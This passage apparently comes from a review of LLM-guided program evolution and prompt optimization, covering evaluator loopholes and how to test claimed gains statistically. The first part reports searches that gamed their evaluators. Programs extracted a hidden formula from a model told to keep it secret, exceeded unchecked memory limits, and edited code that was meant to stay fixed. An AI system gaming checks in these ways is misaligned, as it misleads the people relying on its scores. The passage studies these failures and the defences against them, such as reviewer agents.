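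A language model used as part of the evaluator can leak the answer. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that guess a hidden mathematical function. The programs could ask simple questions of a cheap model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. Some questions made the model repeat the formula in its reply, and the highest-scoring programs became the ones that extracted the formula fastest. The researchers then restricted the model to yes-or-no answers.

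Other groups have had similar trouble. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, an AlphaEvolve user reports that the system created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. The evaluator didn't check how many items a program kept, so a program could keep more than its limit. The researchers added the check, repaired two programs and tested them again. In a later run, the search altered code that was supposed to stay fixed. The prompt had never mentioned the markers around the editable part. The researchers discarded the final program and reported an earlier one.

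*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The designs improved less on the test data than they had appeared to during the search, and the researchers list unintentional reward hacking as one of the problems they encountered.

A candidate that exploits a loophole in the evaluator can spoil a whole search if its inflated score gets it chosen as a parent every time. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluator and flags any that seem to exploit a loophole, and the search never uses those as parents. Such reviews help but don't catch everything. AlphaEvolve's users had an agent look for common loopholes before a run began, but new ones still appeared during the runs.

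### Checking a gain

The winner needs to be tested on questions that the search did not use. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes a loop with a budget of 1,280 evaluations, for which testing the first and last versions on 64 unused items would add 128 evaluations, or a tenth. But 64 items can confirm only a large gain. If two prompts have similar accuracy, and one is right where the other is wrong on a share d of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/n). With d = 0.2, that is 5.6 percentage points for 64 questions and 1 point for 2,000. If the test set is used to choose among several winners, it no longer provides an independent test.

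Repeating an evaluation on the same questions measures how much the model's answers vary, but it can't replace new questions. Suppose a model always solves 60 percent of the questions, never solves 20 percent, and gets the rest right half the time. Its accuracy is 70 percent, and the standard error on 100 questions is 4.6 points. Asking the same 100 questions ten times and averaging the results lowers the standard error to 4.1 points. Asking 1,000 different questions once takes the same number of model calls and lowers it to 1.4. For a single fixed problem, such as packing 26 circles, there are no other questions to ask, so the user has to repeat the whole search.

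A fair comparison of two methods needs equal budgets and scores from data that neither method used. If all prompts were equally good and the validation set had 100 questions, the best validation score would be about 15 points too high for a method that tries 1,000 prompts and 8.6 points too high for one that tries 20. Budgets should be measured in tokens or dollars, as in the comparison by Oved and colleagues.

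Simple edits to the starting prompt can show whether the search was necessary. Marchenko and Somov wrote eleven versions that differed only in one line, the rule for unsure cases. On CivilComments, only 5 of 25 optimized prompts did better than these edits would suggest, and four of the five fell outside the range of strictness that the edits covered, so only one beat them in a direct comparison. Another control is a stronger model with a plain prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4 percent of the chess puzzles with the one-line instruction, far more than any optimized model in the study, but it cost about 54 times as much per move as Flash Lite with the same instruction.
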